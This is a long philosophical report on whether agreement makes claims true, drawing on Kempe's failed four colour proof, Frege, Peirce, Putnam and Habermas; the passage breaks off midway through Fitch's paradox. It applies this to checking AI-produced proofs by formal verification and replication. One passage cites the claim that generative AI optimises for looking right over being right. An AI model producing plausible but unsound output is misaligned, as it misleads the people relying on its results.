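# Truth and social agreement in mathematics and science, and how to check the claims of AI systems

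## The question: being true, being accepted and being checked

Mathematicians and scientists rely on many claims that nearly everyone in their field treats as settled. Philosophers disagree about how that agreement bears on truth. Realists about truth hold that a claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it. Others hold that truth is what inquirers would agree on if inquiry went on long enough or under good enough conditions. Social constructivists hold that communities produce facts, or what counts as facts, through their practices. Some philosophers trace mathematical truth to rules that mathematicians share. The dispute now has a practical side because AI systems produce many proofs and scientific results, and somebody has to decide what to do with each one.

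In ordinary talk, people often confuse several ideas that need separate names. A claim is true if things are as it describes them. A person believes a claim if she takes it to be true, and has a justification for it if she has good grounds, though good grounds can support a falsehood. A community accepts a claim when its members treat it as settled by teaching it, citing it and building on it. Acceptance depends on what people do, so a mathematician can cite a theorem while privately doubting it. Consensus is acceptance by nearly everyone judged competent on the question. Checking a claim means doing something that could have shown it to be wrong.

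### Kempe's proof, 1879 to 1890

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie seems to have been the first to conjecture it, in or before 1852. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, an article in an online archive of the history of mathematics, describes what happened next. In June 1878 Arthur Cayley asked the London Mathematical Society whether anyone had solved the problem. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied under Cayley, announced a proof in *Nature* on 17 July 1879 and published it that year in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. A mathematician named Story read the paper before publication and simplified parts of it.

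Kempe argued by contradiction. He supposed that some map needs five colours, and considered such a map with as few regions as possible. Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of regions, borders and meeting points, implies that at least one region has five neighbours or fewer. Removing that region leaves a smaller map, so four colours are enough for it. Kempe then had to put the region back in a colour that none of its neighbours has.

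With three neighbours, a colour is always free for the missing region. Kempe correctly handled four neighbours in four different colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around the region, using what is now called a Kempe chain. The chain consists of the red neighbour and every region that can be reached from it by crossing only red and green regions. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves the map properly coloured. If the chain misses the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing region. If the chain includes the green neighbour, it forms a ring with the missing region that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so a blue-yellow swap starting at the blue neighbour frees blue instead.

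Kempe's proof failed for a region with five neighbours. If the neighbours use all four colours, one colour, say red, appears twice. In the hardest case Kempe tried to remove both reds with two swaps, exchanging red with yellow in a chain starting from one red neighbour and red with green in a chain starting from the other. Either swap is valid by itself, but in 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which the two interfere. Heawood wrote that "either transposition would remove a red, both may not remove both reds". Sipka explains in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* that the two chains can touch, and two regions that share a border then have the same colour after both swaps.

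Mathematicians seem to have accepted the proof in the meantime, though the evidence is indirect. Dirac, in *Percy John Heawood*, an obituary of 1963, wrote that it appears to have been "accepted as valid by all concerned". Cayley did not raise the problem again, and Heawood himself called Kempe's argument the "now apparently recognised proof". Peter Guthrie Tait, professor of natural philosophy at Edinburgh, had by 1880 produced several proofs of his own. In *Remarks on the previous Communication* (1880), he called them "more than sufficient to prove the truth of the theorem" but short on insight. He thought much the same of Kempe's proof, and did not suspect an error in it. Tait's published proof was also wrong, and according to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) it too stood for eleven years. Kempe's election to the Royal Society in 1881 is weaker evidence that his proof was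 accepted, because his proposers cited his work in kinematics, according to MacTutor's *Alfred Bray Kempe*.

Heawood's map can be coloured with four colours, so it was not a counterexample to the theorem, but Kempe's procedure fails to find such a colouring. Kempe himself reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said that he could not fix it. Heawood kept enough of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* shows how Kempe's other ideas contributed to the proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976 with the help of a computer.

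Suppose a mathematician in 1885 had read Kempe's paper and taught the theorem to students. Her belief in the theorem was true, and she had respectable grounds for it, a published argument by a capable author that her colleagues accepted, but the argument had a hole in it. Her community was right that four colours suffice but wrong that Kempe had proved it. It seems that nobody had tried the double swap on an awkward map. Sipka suggests this was because Kempe's argument is almost entirely in prose, and none of his sixteen diagrams, nearly all of them simple illustrations of terms, works through a difficult map.

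### Two claims about agreement

The constitutive claim is that agreement is what makes a claim true. For example, a banknote is worth ten pounds because people treat it as worth ten pounds. The evidential claim is that agreement is a sign, strong or weak, that a claim is true. When every forecaster expects rain tomorrow, their agreement is a reason to take an umbrella but has no effect on the weather.

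Someone who thinks that mathematical facts, like facts about the weather, don't depend on agreement can hold the evidential claim without the constitutive one. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) quotes a passage from 1739 in which David Hume came close to stating the evidential claim. Hume wrote that a mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time he runs over it, grows further when his friends approve, and is highest when the learned world assents. The passage describes confidence and doesn't imply that assent makes the proof correct. Granville, a number theorist at Montreal, is easy to misread on this point because his interview with Quanta Magazine has a title that sounds constitutive, *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*. In the interview, he makes the modest evidential claim that mathematicians hope a proof is correct because many people have tried it from different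 perspectives.

Accepting the constitutive claim without the evidential one is less familiar, but coherent. Someone might hold that truth consists in ideal agreement and also think that present agreement, shaped by fashion and funding, is a poor guide to where inquiry would end. Only someone who thinks that *present* agreement makes claims true has to accept both claims, because on that view present agreement guarantees truth and is therefore trivially a sign of it.

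The years from 1879 to 1890 are awkward for that simplest version of the constitutive claim. Its defender has to say that Kempe's argument was a valid proof in 1885 and ceased to be one in 1890. But on Heawood's map the double swap gives two bordering regions the same colour, and it would have done so in 1885 if anyone had tried it. Charles de la Vallée Poussin found the error again in 1896, apparently unaware of Heawood's work, as one would expect if the fault lay in the argument and not in anyone's opinion of it. The defender also has to say that the theorem was true for eleven years, not true for the next eighty-six, and then true again. When MacTutor writes that the theorem went back to being a conjecture in 1890, it is describing the theorem's standing among mathematicians, not proposing a theory of truth.

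Defenders of the constitutive claim have two better replies. They can say that what counts is agreement on the rules for judging proofs, not agreement on Kempe's paper. Mathematicians in 1885 already agreed that a step in a general proof must work in every case, so Kempe's argument failed by their own rules before anyone noticed. Defenders can also say that only ideal agreement counts, and that Kempe's argument would never have had it. Either reply deals with the case, but it also means that what a community accepts at a given moment doesn't decide what is true, even though someone facing a new claim has only that to go on.

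The evidential claim, that general acceptance is a sign of truth, is easier to defend because signs can mislead. Mathematicians generally accepted both the theorem, which was true, and Kempe's proof of it, which was flawed. But the claim has little content until someone specifies how strong the sign is and when it fails. The theorem's truth also does little to vindicate its acceptance, because mathematicians relied on an argument that did not establish it and would have seemed just as convincing if the theorem had been false.

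### What makes a check independent

An independent check is a test whose result doesn't depend on who made the claim or what others think of it, and which doesn't share the claimant's likely errors. Working through Heawood's map is an independent check, because anyone can colour it, carry out the two swaps and look for a clash, and Kempe's reputation cannot change what they see. Story's reading before publication probably was not, because a reader who follows the author's prose in order, with the author's simple pictures in view, is likely to miss the same faulty step. Judges make correlated errors when a shared source, training or method leads them to go wrong together. Counting how many judges agree cannot reveal this. In 1880, Kempe's and Tait's mistaken proofs of the same true theorem must have looked very much like confirmation.

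Few people run many checks themselves, so most of what anyone knows about a proof comes from other people, and it matters a good deal which people. Someone who worked through the colouring of Heawood's map in 1890 had run the check. A member of the London Mathematical Society who heard Kempe report his own error was trusting someone who had checked the argument and had every reason to wish there were no error. That trust depends on a particular person's honesty and competence, and a doubter can repeat the work. A student in 1885 who had heard that the problem was solved was in a weaker position, because he was trusting general opinion, which can be widely held but based on very few readings of the proof.

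This has not changed much. Granville quotes the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, who observes that very few people study the details of any given argument, and that a much larger group learns only roughly how it relates to other work. Granville describes spending weeks refereeing a 104-page paper without feeling that he had to check every detail, because he trusted the authors' technical skill. That is a sensible use of an expert's time, but it means that many mathematicians who use the published result may be relying on one colleague's partial reading. When a claim is said to have been verified, it is useful to ask who checked it and what they would have seen if it were wrong.

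### Why AI makes the question pressing

From 1879, mathematicians had eleven years to consider one new proof of the four colour theorem. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) considers what would happen if AI systems could do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics. He argues that, unless policies and habits changed, they would produce proofs faster than anyone could verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone could write them up readably. Some of this has already happened. A public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. Tao thinks many are likely to be correct, but no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and in several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to judge the proofs.

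A proof's plausibility is weaker evidence that it is correct than it used to be. Tao argues that generative AI optimises for looking right over being right, which makes it unusually likely to pass a test without having the quality the test was meant to detect. Readers who accept a proof because it is fluent and looks like other correct proofs are relying on the features that generative AI is best at producing. People can also write wrong proofs that are accepted for these reasons, as Kempe did.

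Distrusting every AI answer works no better than trusting every one. Tao reports a controlled trial from the First Proof project, in which experts refereed the answers of four AI systems to ten unpublished research problems. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that the referees judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. A mathematician who treated every answer the same way could not have kept these solutions while rejecting the failures.

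A well-founded rejection can still leave open whether a proof is correct. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist and an outsider to mathematics, describes submitting a long paper which claimed that no three-by-three magic square has nine different square numbers as its entries. The reviewer declined to look for an error, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one, and advised Fukui to rewrite the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Only the rewriting exposed the gap, a claim that the manuscript had never proved. The reviewer had been right, but Fukui calls the judgement a forecast, and the reviewer would have said the same about a correct paper.

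The two most important kinds of check in this report are formal proof and replication. A formal proof is written so that every step follows by explicit rules a computer can apply. Replication means repeating an experiment or analysis, preferably with different people doing the work, to see whether it gives the same result.

This report tests the practical thesis that people should settle the claims of AI systems by checking them independently, not by accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a claim here includes believing it because it reads well or because experts seem content with it, and rejecting one includes dismissing it because a machine produced it.

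The thesis has serious opponents, some of whom doubt that machine checks deserve the trust it places in them. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) says that a proof that passes Lean's check is guaranteed to establish its statement and that nobody needs to read it. Granville told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that such a check is in some ways only as good as the people who translate the proof into Lean, and that he was not sure it was more secure than most human work. Tao has a different objection, since he considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. In the laboratory sciences, a check may take years or may not exist, and in the meantime people have to act on what experts think.

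There is also a philosophical objection from the constitutive side. Mathematicians and scientists decide together what counts as a proper check. If their agreement on the rules is what makes a result correct, then checking is another way of consulting the community, and the contrast the thesis depends on is much less sharp than it looks.

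## The view that truth does not depend on agreement

Realists about truth deny that agreement makes a result correct, whether people agree on the result itself or on the rules for judging it. The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the best-known statement of this position in the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), his attempt to derive arithmetic from logic alone. Frege held that being true is different from being taken to be true, whether by one person, many people, or everyone.

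Frege's opponents treated the laws of logic as laws of psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007), Frege was particularly scathing about Benno Erdmann, who identified truth with general consensus. Frege objected that psychological laws describe the conditions under which people accept a judgement. At most, they could support an instruction to think as people currently think, which can't be used to check whether that thinking is correct. Erdmann also suggested that the laws of logic might hold only for humans, which Frege took to be the same confusion. He called the laws of truth "boundary stones set in an eternal foundation", which human thinking can overrun but cannot shift.

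Frege admitted that justification has to stop somewhere. A logician can justify one law by deriving it from others, but can't derive the most basic laws from anything. Frege thought that even if human beings can't help accepting those laws, this explains at most why people hold them true and gives no ground for their truth. Travis (2023), in *Logic’s Rule*, ranks the distinction between being true and being held true as Frege's most important contribution to philosophy.

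Frege's own book soon provided an example. One of its axioms, Basic Law V, in effect guaranteed that for any condition, such as being a horse, there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the collection of all collections that do not contain themselves. If that collection contains itself, then it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does. Frege's system was therefore inconsistent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic, Theorem, and Foundations for Arithmetic* explains. Basic Law V had never been true, though Frege had believed it for years. He tried to repair the axiom in an afterword to the book's second volume.

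### Correspondence and deflation

Many realists accept the correspondence theory of truth, on which a claim is true if it corresponds to a fact and false if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that to say of what is that it is, is true. On this theory, facts about dinosaurs make a claim about dinosaurs true or false, whatever palaeontologists believe. The theory has well-known difficulties. For example, Rasmussen (2018) notes in *Truth, correspondence theory of* that it is unclear what in reality the truth that there are no hobbits could correspond to.

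Deflationists hold that the equivalence schema covers everything significant about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) gives the schema as follows: "p" is true if and only if p, where any statement can replace "p". The word "true" is still useful, because it lets someone endorse everything Smith says without repeating it all. Some philosophers count Frege as a forerunner, since he observed that "It is true that I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "I smell the scent of violets". Frege insisted that truth is independent of opinion, even though he rejected the correspondence theory.

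Deflationism supports independence because the right-hand side of the schema doesn't mention anyone's opinion, unless "p" is about opinions. The encyclopedia's examples show the extent of this support. The physical nature of the solar system explains why it is true that the Earth revolves around the Sun, while political history explains why it is true that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela. The two truths have no common explanation, so agreement cannot be what makes every truth true. But political history consists partly of what people decided and recognised, so agreement does help to make Caracas the capital.

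The correspondence theory also leaves open whether facts depend on minds. Kirkham (1998), in *The common essence of correspondence theories*, points out that someone can accept the theory and still hold that they do, as the idealist philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart did. Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, a leading statement of deflationism, treats the dispute over scientific realism as largely separate from the theory of truth. A realist about mathematics or physics must therefore also claim that the facts in those subjects do not consist in agreement. Three arguments bear on this claim.

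### The equivalence argument

The simplest argument combines the equivalence schema with the constitutive claim:

1. "The Earth goes round the Sun" is true if and only if the Earth goes round the Sun.
2. Suppose that a claim is true if and only if the community of experts accepts it.
3. Then the Earth goes round the Sun if and only if the experts accept that it does.
4. Europe's astronomers did not accept this in 1400, and by 1700 most of them did.
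5. So the Earth began to go round the Sun at some time in between.

Correspondence theorists and deflationists both accept the first step, and historians can confirm the fourth, so the supposition in the second step must be rejected. Its defender might reply that astronomers came to accept that the Earth had *always* moved, so its motion did not start in the seventeenth century. But on the defender's own view, the Earth was not moving in 1400, because astronomers then did not accept that it was. The same view implies that by 1700 the Earth had been moving in 1400. The reply therefore requires the past to change when astronomers change their minds.

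Acceptance also behaves differently from truth in logic. An "or" statement is true only if at least one of its halves is true, but people can accept the whole statement without accepting either half. In 1870, mathematicians accepted that four colours either were or were not enough for every map, but they accepted neither alternative. If acceptance were truth, the whole statement would have been true while neither half was. Someone who equates truth with acceptance can avoid this result by refusing to assert such statements until one half has a proof, but that means giving up the law of excluded middle, which most mathematicians use daily.

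Relativists hold that claims are true only for particular people or groups. They say it was true for astronomers in 1700 that the Earth moves, but not for those in 1400. This avoids a contradiction and doesn't imply that the Earth suddenly started moving. However, it means relativists can't say whether the Earth was moving in 1400, only whether that was true for a given group.

The argument does little damage to the view that truth is ideal agreement. On that view, the Earth goes round the Sun if and only if inquirers would agree that it does, given enough time or good enough conditions, so it doesn't matter when astronomers actually agreed. A realist who is optimistic about inquiry could even accept this equivalence and disagree only about which side explains the other. The realist says that inquirers would agree because the Earth moves, and that its motion is explained by gravity and the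 history of the solar system, with no reference to inquirers. The defender of ideal agreement then has to say what agreement adds to that explanation.

### The argument from error

Communities sometimes find out that they were wrong, meaning that a claim they accepted was false even while they accepted it. If acceptance makes a claim true, this could never happen, and they can only have changed their minds. When Heawood published his map in 1890, his colleagues still accepted Kempe's proof. On this view, the proof had no error for him to discover, and he was mistaken when he wrote and became right by persuading them.

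An opponent could consistently reply that "discovery" is just a flattering name for a community's latest change of mind, but that does not explain why Kempe gave up his own proof.

A community can still be wrong even if only agreement on rules counts. People may accept a forged banknote for years, but it is still a forgery, because the agreed rule is about where a note comes from, not whether shopkeepers take it. The reply has more difficulty when the rules themselves are wrong. Basic Law V was one of Frege's rules, and applying it correctly led to a contradiction. A defender can fairly answer that the axiom broke a deeper rule against contradictions, which Frege and Russell shared. But the deepest rules can't be judged by deeper ones, so a community could never be wrong about them. Frege agreed that rules at that level can't be justified further, but he held that there is still a truth about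 them.

Relativists can say that mathematicians after 1890 judged their predecessors wrong by later standards. The predecessors could have judged their successors wrong by earlier standards, so the change looks like a difference rather than an improvement. The view that truth is ideal agreement avoids this problem more easily, because it defines an error as whatever further inquiry would overturn. But its defenders must either accept that inquirers at the end of the process cannot be wrong, even if they all share a blind spot, or include having no blind spots among the ideal conditions, which comes close to requiring that the inquirers be right.

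### The regress

In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), the philosopher Paul Boghossian argues against the view that communities make facts and against the relativism its defenders may fall back on. According to a review in the Denver Journal, his objection to the first view is that one group could construct a fact while another constructed its opposite, and both would hold at once. The American philosopher Richard Rorty avoids this contradiction by making every truth relative, a position Boghossian attacks with a regress argument.

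Maurin, in *What's Wrong with Global Cognitive Relativism?* (2025), illustrates the argument with the claim that there have been dinosaurs. A relativist cannot say that this is simply true, only that there have been dinosaurs according to a frame of reference that "we" accept, such as a theory. But that statement is also either simply true, which would make relativism false, or true only according to a frame we accept. In the second case, the relativist has to say that, according to a frame we accept, there is a frame we accept according to which there have been dinosaurs, and so on without end. Boghossian concludes that every ordinary remark would mean something infinitely long, which nobody could express or understand.

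Maurin would like to see relativism refuted but thinks that this argument fails. It assumes that a statement's meaning is the condition under which it is true, and a relativist can reject that theory of meaning. "There have been dinosaurs" can then keep its short, ordinary meaning while its truth depends on a second statement, whose truth depends on a third, and so on. Some philosophers object that no statement in such an endless chain could be true. They assume that every chain of dependence must end in something that depends on nothing else. Maurin replies that this principle is at most a good rule of thumb. Philosophers have defended endless chains in accounts of justification and of existence.

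Her reply is less helpful to someone who equates truth with what a community accepts. Suppose palaeontologists accept that there were dinosaurs. It is then true that they accept this, so on this view they must also accept that they accept it, and so on without end. Each of these claims has a finite meaning, but a community of finite people does not teach or cite infinitely many claims about its own opinions. Palaeontologists therefore do not accept some claim in the series, and on this view that claim is untrue. Since the claim is that they accept the one before it, they do not accept the earlier claim either, and it is also untrue. Repeating this reasoning back to the start of the series leads to the conclusion that there were no dinosaurs.

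One way to avoid the regress is to count what people would accept if asked. This works better, but it replaces a community's actual agreement with what people would say under other conditions, which moves the view towards ideal agreement. Another way is to say that agreement constitutes truth only in science and mathematics, and that claims about what people accept are true or false in their own right. This stops the regress, but it admits facts that don't depend on agreement. It is hard to see why facts about palaeontologists' opinions should be independent of agreement if facts about the bones they study are not.

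Maurin herself puts more hope in an argument that goes back to Plato. If "all truths are relative" is true absolutely, it refutes itself, and if it is only relatively true, it doesn't exclude its own denial. Boghossian thought a relativist could answer that everyone benefits from believing in relativism. Maurin draws on Peter van Inwagen's doubt about this. The advantage of believing that lions eat meat is obvious, but it is hard to see what practical difference believing in relativism would make.

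### Whether independent facts can be known

If a claim could be false even when everyone agrees on it after every available test, truth may seem impossible to know. Nobody can compare human beliefs with the facts without relying on some of those beliefs. Rasmussen reports a strong form of this worry, that if truth requires correspondence with the facts, nobody can know whether any proposition is true.

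Realists usually answer as fallibilists, who hold that knowledge requires a true claim and good grounds for it, but that those grounds need not rule out every possibility of error. Checking a claim also does not require comparing it with a bare fact. By the equivalence schema, finding out whether it is true that Kempe's two swaps clash on Heawood's map just means finding out whether they clash, which a person can do with coloured pencils. Truth can also influence opinion without depending on it. For example, what astronomers see through telescopes affects their beliefs about Jupiter, but those beliefs do not affect the planet.

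This is a good answer to the charge that realists can know nothing, but it has two drawbacks. Fallibilists can test one method only by relying on others, so they cannot prove from a neutral position that their methods as a whole are reliable. They must also admit that some truths are probably beyond anyone's reach. At a given moment seventy million years ago, the number of living dinosaurs was either odd or even, and almost certainly no trace survives to show which. Most realists find this unremarkable, but Charles Peirce and Hilary Putnam, who at times tied truth to the outcome of inquiry, had more reason to be troubled by it. Mathematics is a harder case because numbers have no physical effects that we could detect, a difficulty that philosophers associate with Paul Benacerraf.

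### How philosophers divide

In late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers, 23 per cent of those invited, for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Respondents could endorse more than one view. On truth, 51.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards correspondence and 24.5 per cent deflationism. Only 10.2 per cent chose an epistemic theory, which explains truth through what people could justifiably believe or agree on, and 16.8 per cent gave some other answer. On science, 72.4 per cent supported realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world about as it is, including what nobody can observe, and 15.0 per cent supported anti-realism.

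Opinion was much more divided about mathematics. Platonism, the view that abstract objects such as numbers exist, had 38.4 per cent support, and nominalism, which denies this, had 41.9 per cent. A nominalist does not have to think that agreement makes arithmetic true, but realism about numbers had less support among philosophers than realism about science.

A realist who offered these majorities as proof would be using the standard that Frege rejected. The figures are at most evidence, and how strong they are depends on whether philosophers tend to reach the truth on such questions. Bourget and Chalmers say this is unclear and do not claim that their results are a guide to the truth. The answers also don't correspond neatly to the question about agreement, since correspondence theorists can believe in mind-dependent facts and deflationists can take either side on scientific realism. Most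 respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, so many had similar training and may share its errors. The results also depend on who is asked. *Scientific Realism in the Wild* (2020), a study of scholars in several disciplines, found that natural scientists tended to hold more realist views than either social scientists or historians and philosophers of science.

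## The view that truth is what inquirers would finally agree on

Charles Peirce, Hilary Putnam and Jürgen Habermas all linked truth to an ideal agreement that inquirers may never actually reach. They rejected the view that present agreement makes claims true, because it implies that the Earth started to move when astronomers changed their minds. They also rejected the view that truth has no necessary connection with evidence. On that view, a theory could pass every test that anyone could devise and still be false throughout, and Putnam could make no sense of that possibility.

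### Peirce and the final opinion

Peirce, the American scientist and philosopher who founded pragmatism, held that to make an idea clear, one should work out what practical effects its object would have, because the idea contains nothing more. To call a diamond hard, for example, is to say that few other substances will scratch it. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce applied this rule to truth. Some investigators measure the speed of light from eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use methods devised by Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each method improves. Peirce took this convergence to be a sign of the true opinion, which he defined as the one "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He defined the real as whatever that opinion represents.

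On this view, a claim can be untrue even if everyone accepts it. Peirce allowed that human perversity might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts. The claim would still be untrue, because another species that took up the investigation after our extinction would eventually reject it. In 1908 he wrote that truth can consist only in the satisfaction that inquiry would ultimately reach, not in any actual satisfaction (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*). Bertrand Russell took the "final" opinion to be the last opinion of the last people on Earth. Liszka (2019) answers in *Peirce’s convergence theory of truth redux* that Peirce meant an opinion that nobody has any reason left to doubt and that further inquiry would not change.

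Liszka traces Peirce's confidence in convergence to the law of large numbers. Suppose 30 per cent of the beans in an enormous sack are white, and someone draws beans at random to estimate that share. As the sample grows, the probability that its share of white beans misses 30 per cent by more than a given margin, however small, shrinks towards zero. About 95 in every 100 samples of 100 beans come within nine percentage points of the true share, and for samples of 10,000 beans the margin is about one point. Peirce thought that all reasoning that goes beyond its premises is sampling of this kind, from part to whole. Liszka concludes that convergence on the truth is a mathematically proven possibility, though extinction or other accidents may stop an inquiry early.

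The theorem supports Peirce's view less than this suggests, because it assumes fair draws. If the white beans have settled at the bottom and everyone draws from the top, larger samples will converge on the wrong share. The theorem also assumes that the sack has a definite share of white beans before anyone draws one, and a realist would say that this share is why the samples converge. W. V. Quine objected that numbers can approach a limit but theories can't, because "nearer than" is defined only for numbers. Liszka replies that in Peirce's account it is the method of testing that converges, and that inquirers may throw out whole theories along the way. This answers Quine's objection, but the claim that a method is reliable does not explain what makes a theory true.

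Peirce himself became more cautious. In 1878 he had written that followers of science were "fully persuaded" that investigation would settle every question they applied it to. In 1893 he changed this to "animated by a cheerful hope", and changed "great law" to "great hope". According to Liszka, the philosophers Cheryl Misak and Christopher Hookway think that Peirce now regarded convergence only as something inquirers have to hope for when they take up a question. Liszka disagrees, because as late as 1902 Peirce claimed that properly conducted induction, continued indefinitely, could not end in a false conclusion. The disagreement matters because a single unanswerable question would refute a law of convergence, but inquirers could still hope for convergence on the question before them even if many others were unanswerable.

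### Putnam and Habermas

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam described truth as an idealisation of rational acceptability. On this view, a statement is true if people would have good grounds for it under ideal conditions for finding out. He said that these conditions, like frictionless surfaces in physics, can't be achieved, and that we can't even be certain we have come close to them. Wright (2000) recounts in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* that many readers thought Putnam meant a single perfect state of knowledge in which every question has its answer. Putnam rejected that reading in 1990, saying that the right conditions depend on the statement. To find out whether there is a chair in his study, for example, a person should stand in the study in good light, sober and with good eyesight, and look.

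In a 1973 essay, the German social philosopher Habermas argued that anyone who asserts something claims that it is true and, if challenged, can make good on that claim only by giving arguments. He called this exchange a discourse. For Habermas, to call a statement true is to promise that a rational discourse would end in agreement on it. Melchior (1992), in *Postmoderne Konflikte um den Konsensus-Begriff*, stresses that Habermas was explaining the sense of the word "true" and offered neither a definition nor a test.

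Agreement counts only if the discussion is fair. Galán Vélez (2014), in *Verdad pragmática y verdad consensual en Habermas*, gives Habermas's four conditions:

- The debate is public and open to everyone it affects.
- All participants have an equal right to speak.
- Nobody uses force, so the only pressure comes from the better argument.
- Everyone is sincere.

Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, later proposed comparable norms for scientific criticism. Habermas later restated his formula negatively, defining a true statement as one that would withstand every attempt to refute it under these conditions. Galán Vélez notes that this moves the burden of proof from those who assert a claim to those who deny it.

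On either account, the number of people who hold a view has no bearing on whether it is true. If nine hundred people shout down a hundred, they have shown nothing about the question, and even a polite majority still has to answer a lone critic who has a good objection. A crowd in the corridor outside Putnam's study could not outvote the one person who has gone in and looked.

### Facts that leave no trace

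The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* uses the example of whether Julius Caesar's heart skipped a beat as he crossed the Rubicon. Nobody recorded whether it did, and presumably no trace survives. If investigators would never agree on the answer, however long they inquired, the view that truth is ideal agreement seems to imply that neither answer is true.

Peirce saw the problem but was optimistic. He wrote that a few years earlier nobody would have said we could ever know what the stars are made of, and he asked who could say what a billion years of science might discover. The comparison is weak because starlight had been arriving all along, and scientists only had to learn how to interpret it. They can't interpret evidence that no longer exists, and Peirce gave no reason to think that every past event leaves evidence that survives.

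Michael Dummett, a British philosopher whose ideas on truth developed alongside Putnam's, was willing to give up the principle that every statement is either true or false. If a statement can be true only when someone could find out that it is, then we can't assume that a question has a true answer when we have no guarantee that anyone could find it. Wright thinks that a follower of Peirce should say the same. The position is consistent, but it is hard to believe that it applies to a statement about a heartbeat.

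A better reply appeals to what a well-placed investigator would find, rather than to what inquirers would agree on at the end of inquiry. Wright discusses Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. A witness in the house may have been best placed to judge whether she did it, even if nobody can be there now. Similarly, a doctor taking Caesar's pulse at the Rubicon would have noticed a missed beat. But the doctor would have noticed it because the heart missed a beat, and realists hold that facts explain findings in this way. Taking Caesar's pulse might also have startled him and changed his heartbeat, so the doctor's finding might differ from what his heart did when nobody was checking.

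### Ideal conditions that alter the facts

Philosophers call this problem the conditional fallacy. It arises when someone defines a fact by what would happen under certain conditions, and bringing about those conditions could change the fact. Suppose Caesar's heart beat steadily that day, but would have skipped a beat if a doctor had taken his pulse. The doctor would then have believed, correctly, that it skipped. Defining truth by what such an inquirer would have believed therefore implies that Caesar's heart did skip a beat, when it didn't.

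Wright gives a starker example, the statement that inquirers will never reach ideal conditions. According to the definition, this statement is true if and only if inquirers in ideal conditions would believe it. They would not believe it, because they would know that they had reached those conditions. So the statement is false, and it follows from a definition of truth alone that inquirers will one day reach ideal conditions.

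Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, reached a still stronger conclusion in 1982. Let Q be the statement that conditions are ideal. In outline, the argument as Brogaard and Salerno (2005) reconstruct it in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy* runs as follows:

1. Necessarily, Q is true if and only if people would believe Q in ideal conditions.
2. Suppose that conditions are ideal. Then Q is true, so by step 1 people would believe Q in ideal conditions. Since conditions are ideal, they do believe it.
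3. So, necessarily, if conditions are ideal, people believe that they are.
4. It follows that people *would* believe Q if conditions were ideal.
5. By step 1 again, Q is true, and conditions are ideal already.
6. All of this follows from a thesis that is supposedly necessary, so conditions are necessarily ideal.

Human inquirers might never have existed, so they can't be what makes conditions necessarily ideal. Plantinga concluded that the only sensible way to hold this view of truth is to believe in God. Wright points out that the same reasoning applies to a realist who says only that the truths are what an all-knowing being would believe if one existed. The reasoning would then prove from this harmless claim that such a being exists, so something must be wrong with the form of the definition.

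Brogaard and Salerno observe that Plantinga's argument needs one set of conditions that is ideal for judging every statement. Putnam's 1990 position gave each statement its own ideal conditions, so conditions that are good for judging whether there is a chair in the study might not be good for judging whether those conditions hold. Wright doubts this, since a clear-headed person in a well-lit study seems well placed to judge both. In any case, giving each statement its own conditions doesn't help with the doctor's grip. Brogaard and Salerno conclude that definitions of this type can't avoid some version of the fallacy without a radical change in logic.

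To repair this view, Wright proposes that if people were to judge a claim in good enough conditions, it would be true if and only if they believed it. In Caesar's case, this implies only that a doctor examining him in such conditions would have been right about the state of his heart during the examination. It implies nothing about a heart that no doctor examines, and Wright accepts that the principle can't define truth. The principle still has some content, provided that someone can describe the good conditions without simply saying "whatever it takes to be right".

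### Fitch's argument

In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published a different kind of objection, which an anonymous referee had sent him in 1945. In 2005 scholars identified the referee as Alonzo Church. The objection is that if every truth can be known, then every truth is actually known by somebody at some time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) sets out the proof. Kp means that somebody, at some time, knows that p, ◇ means "it is possible that", and ¬ means "not". The proof assumes that knowing "p and q" involves knowing p and knowing q, and that people can know only what is true. It also assumes that whatever logic proves is necessarily true, and that what is necessarily false is impossible.

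1. Every truth is knowable: for any p, if p, then ◇Kp.
2. Suppose that there is a truth nobody ever knows: p and ¬Kp. For example, the number of dinosaurs alive at a certain moment was odd, and nobody ever knows that it was.
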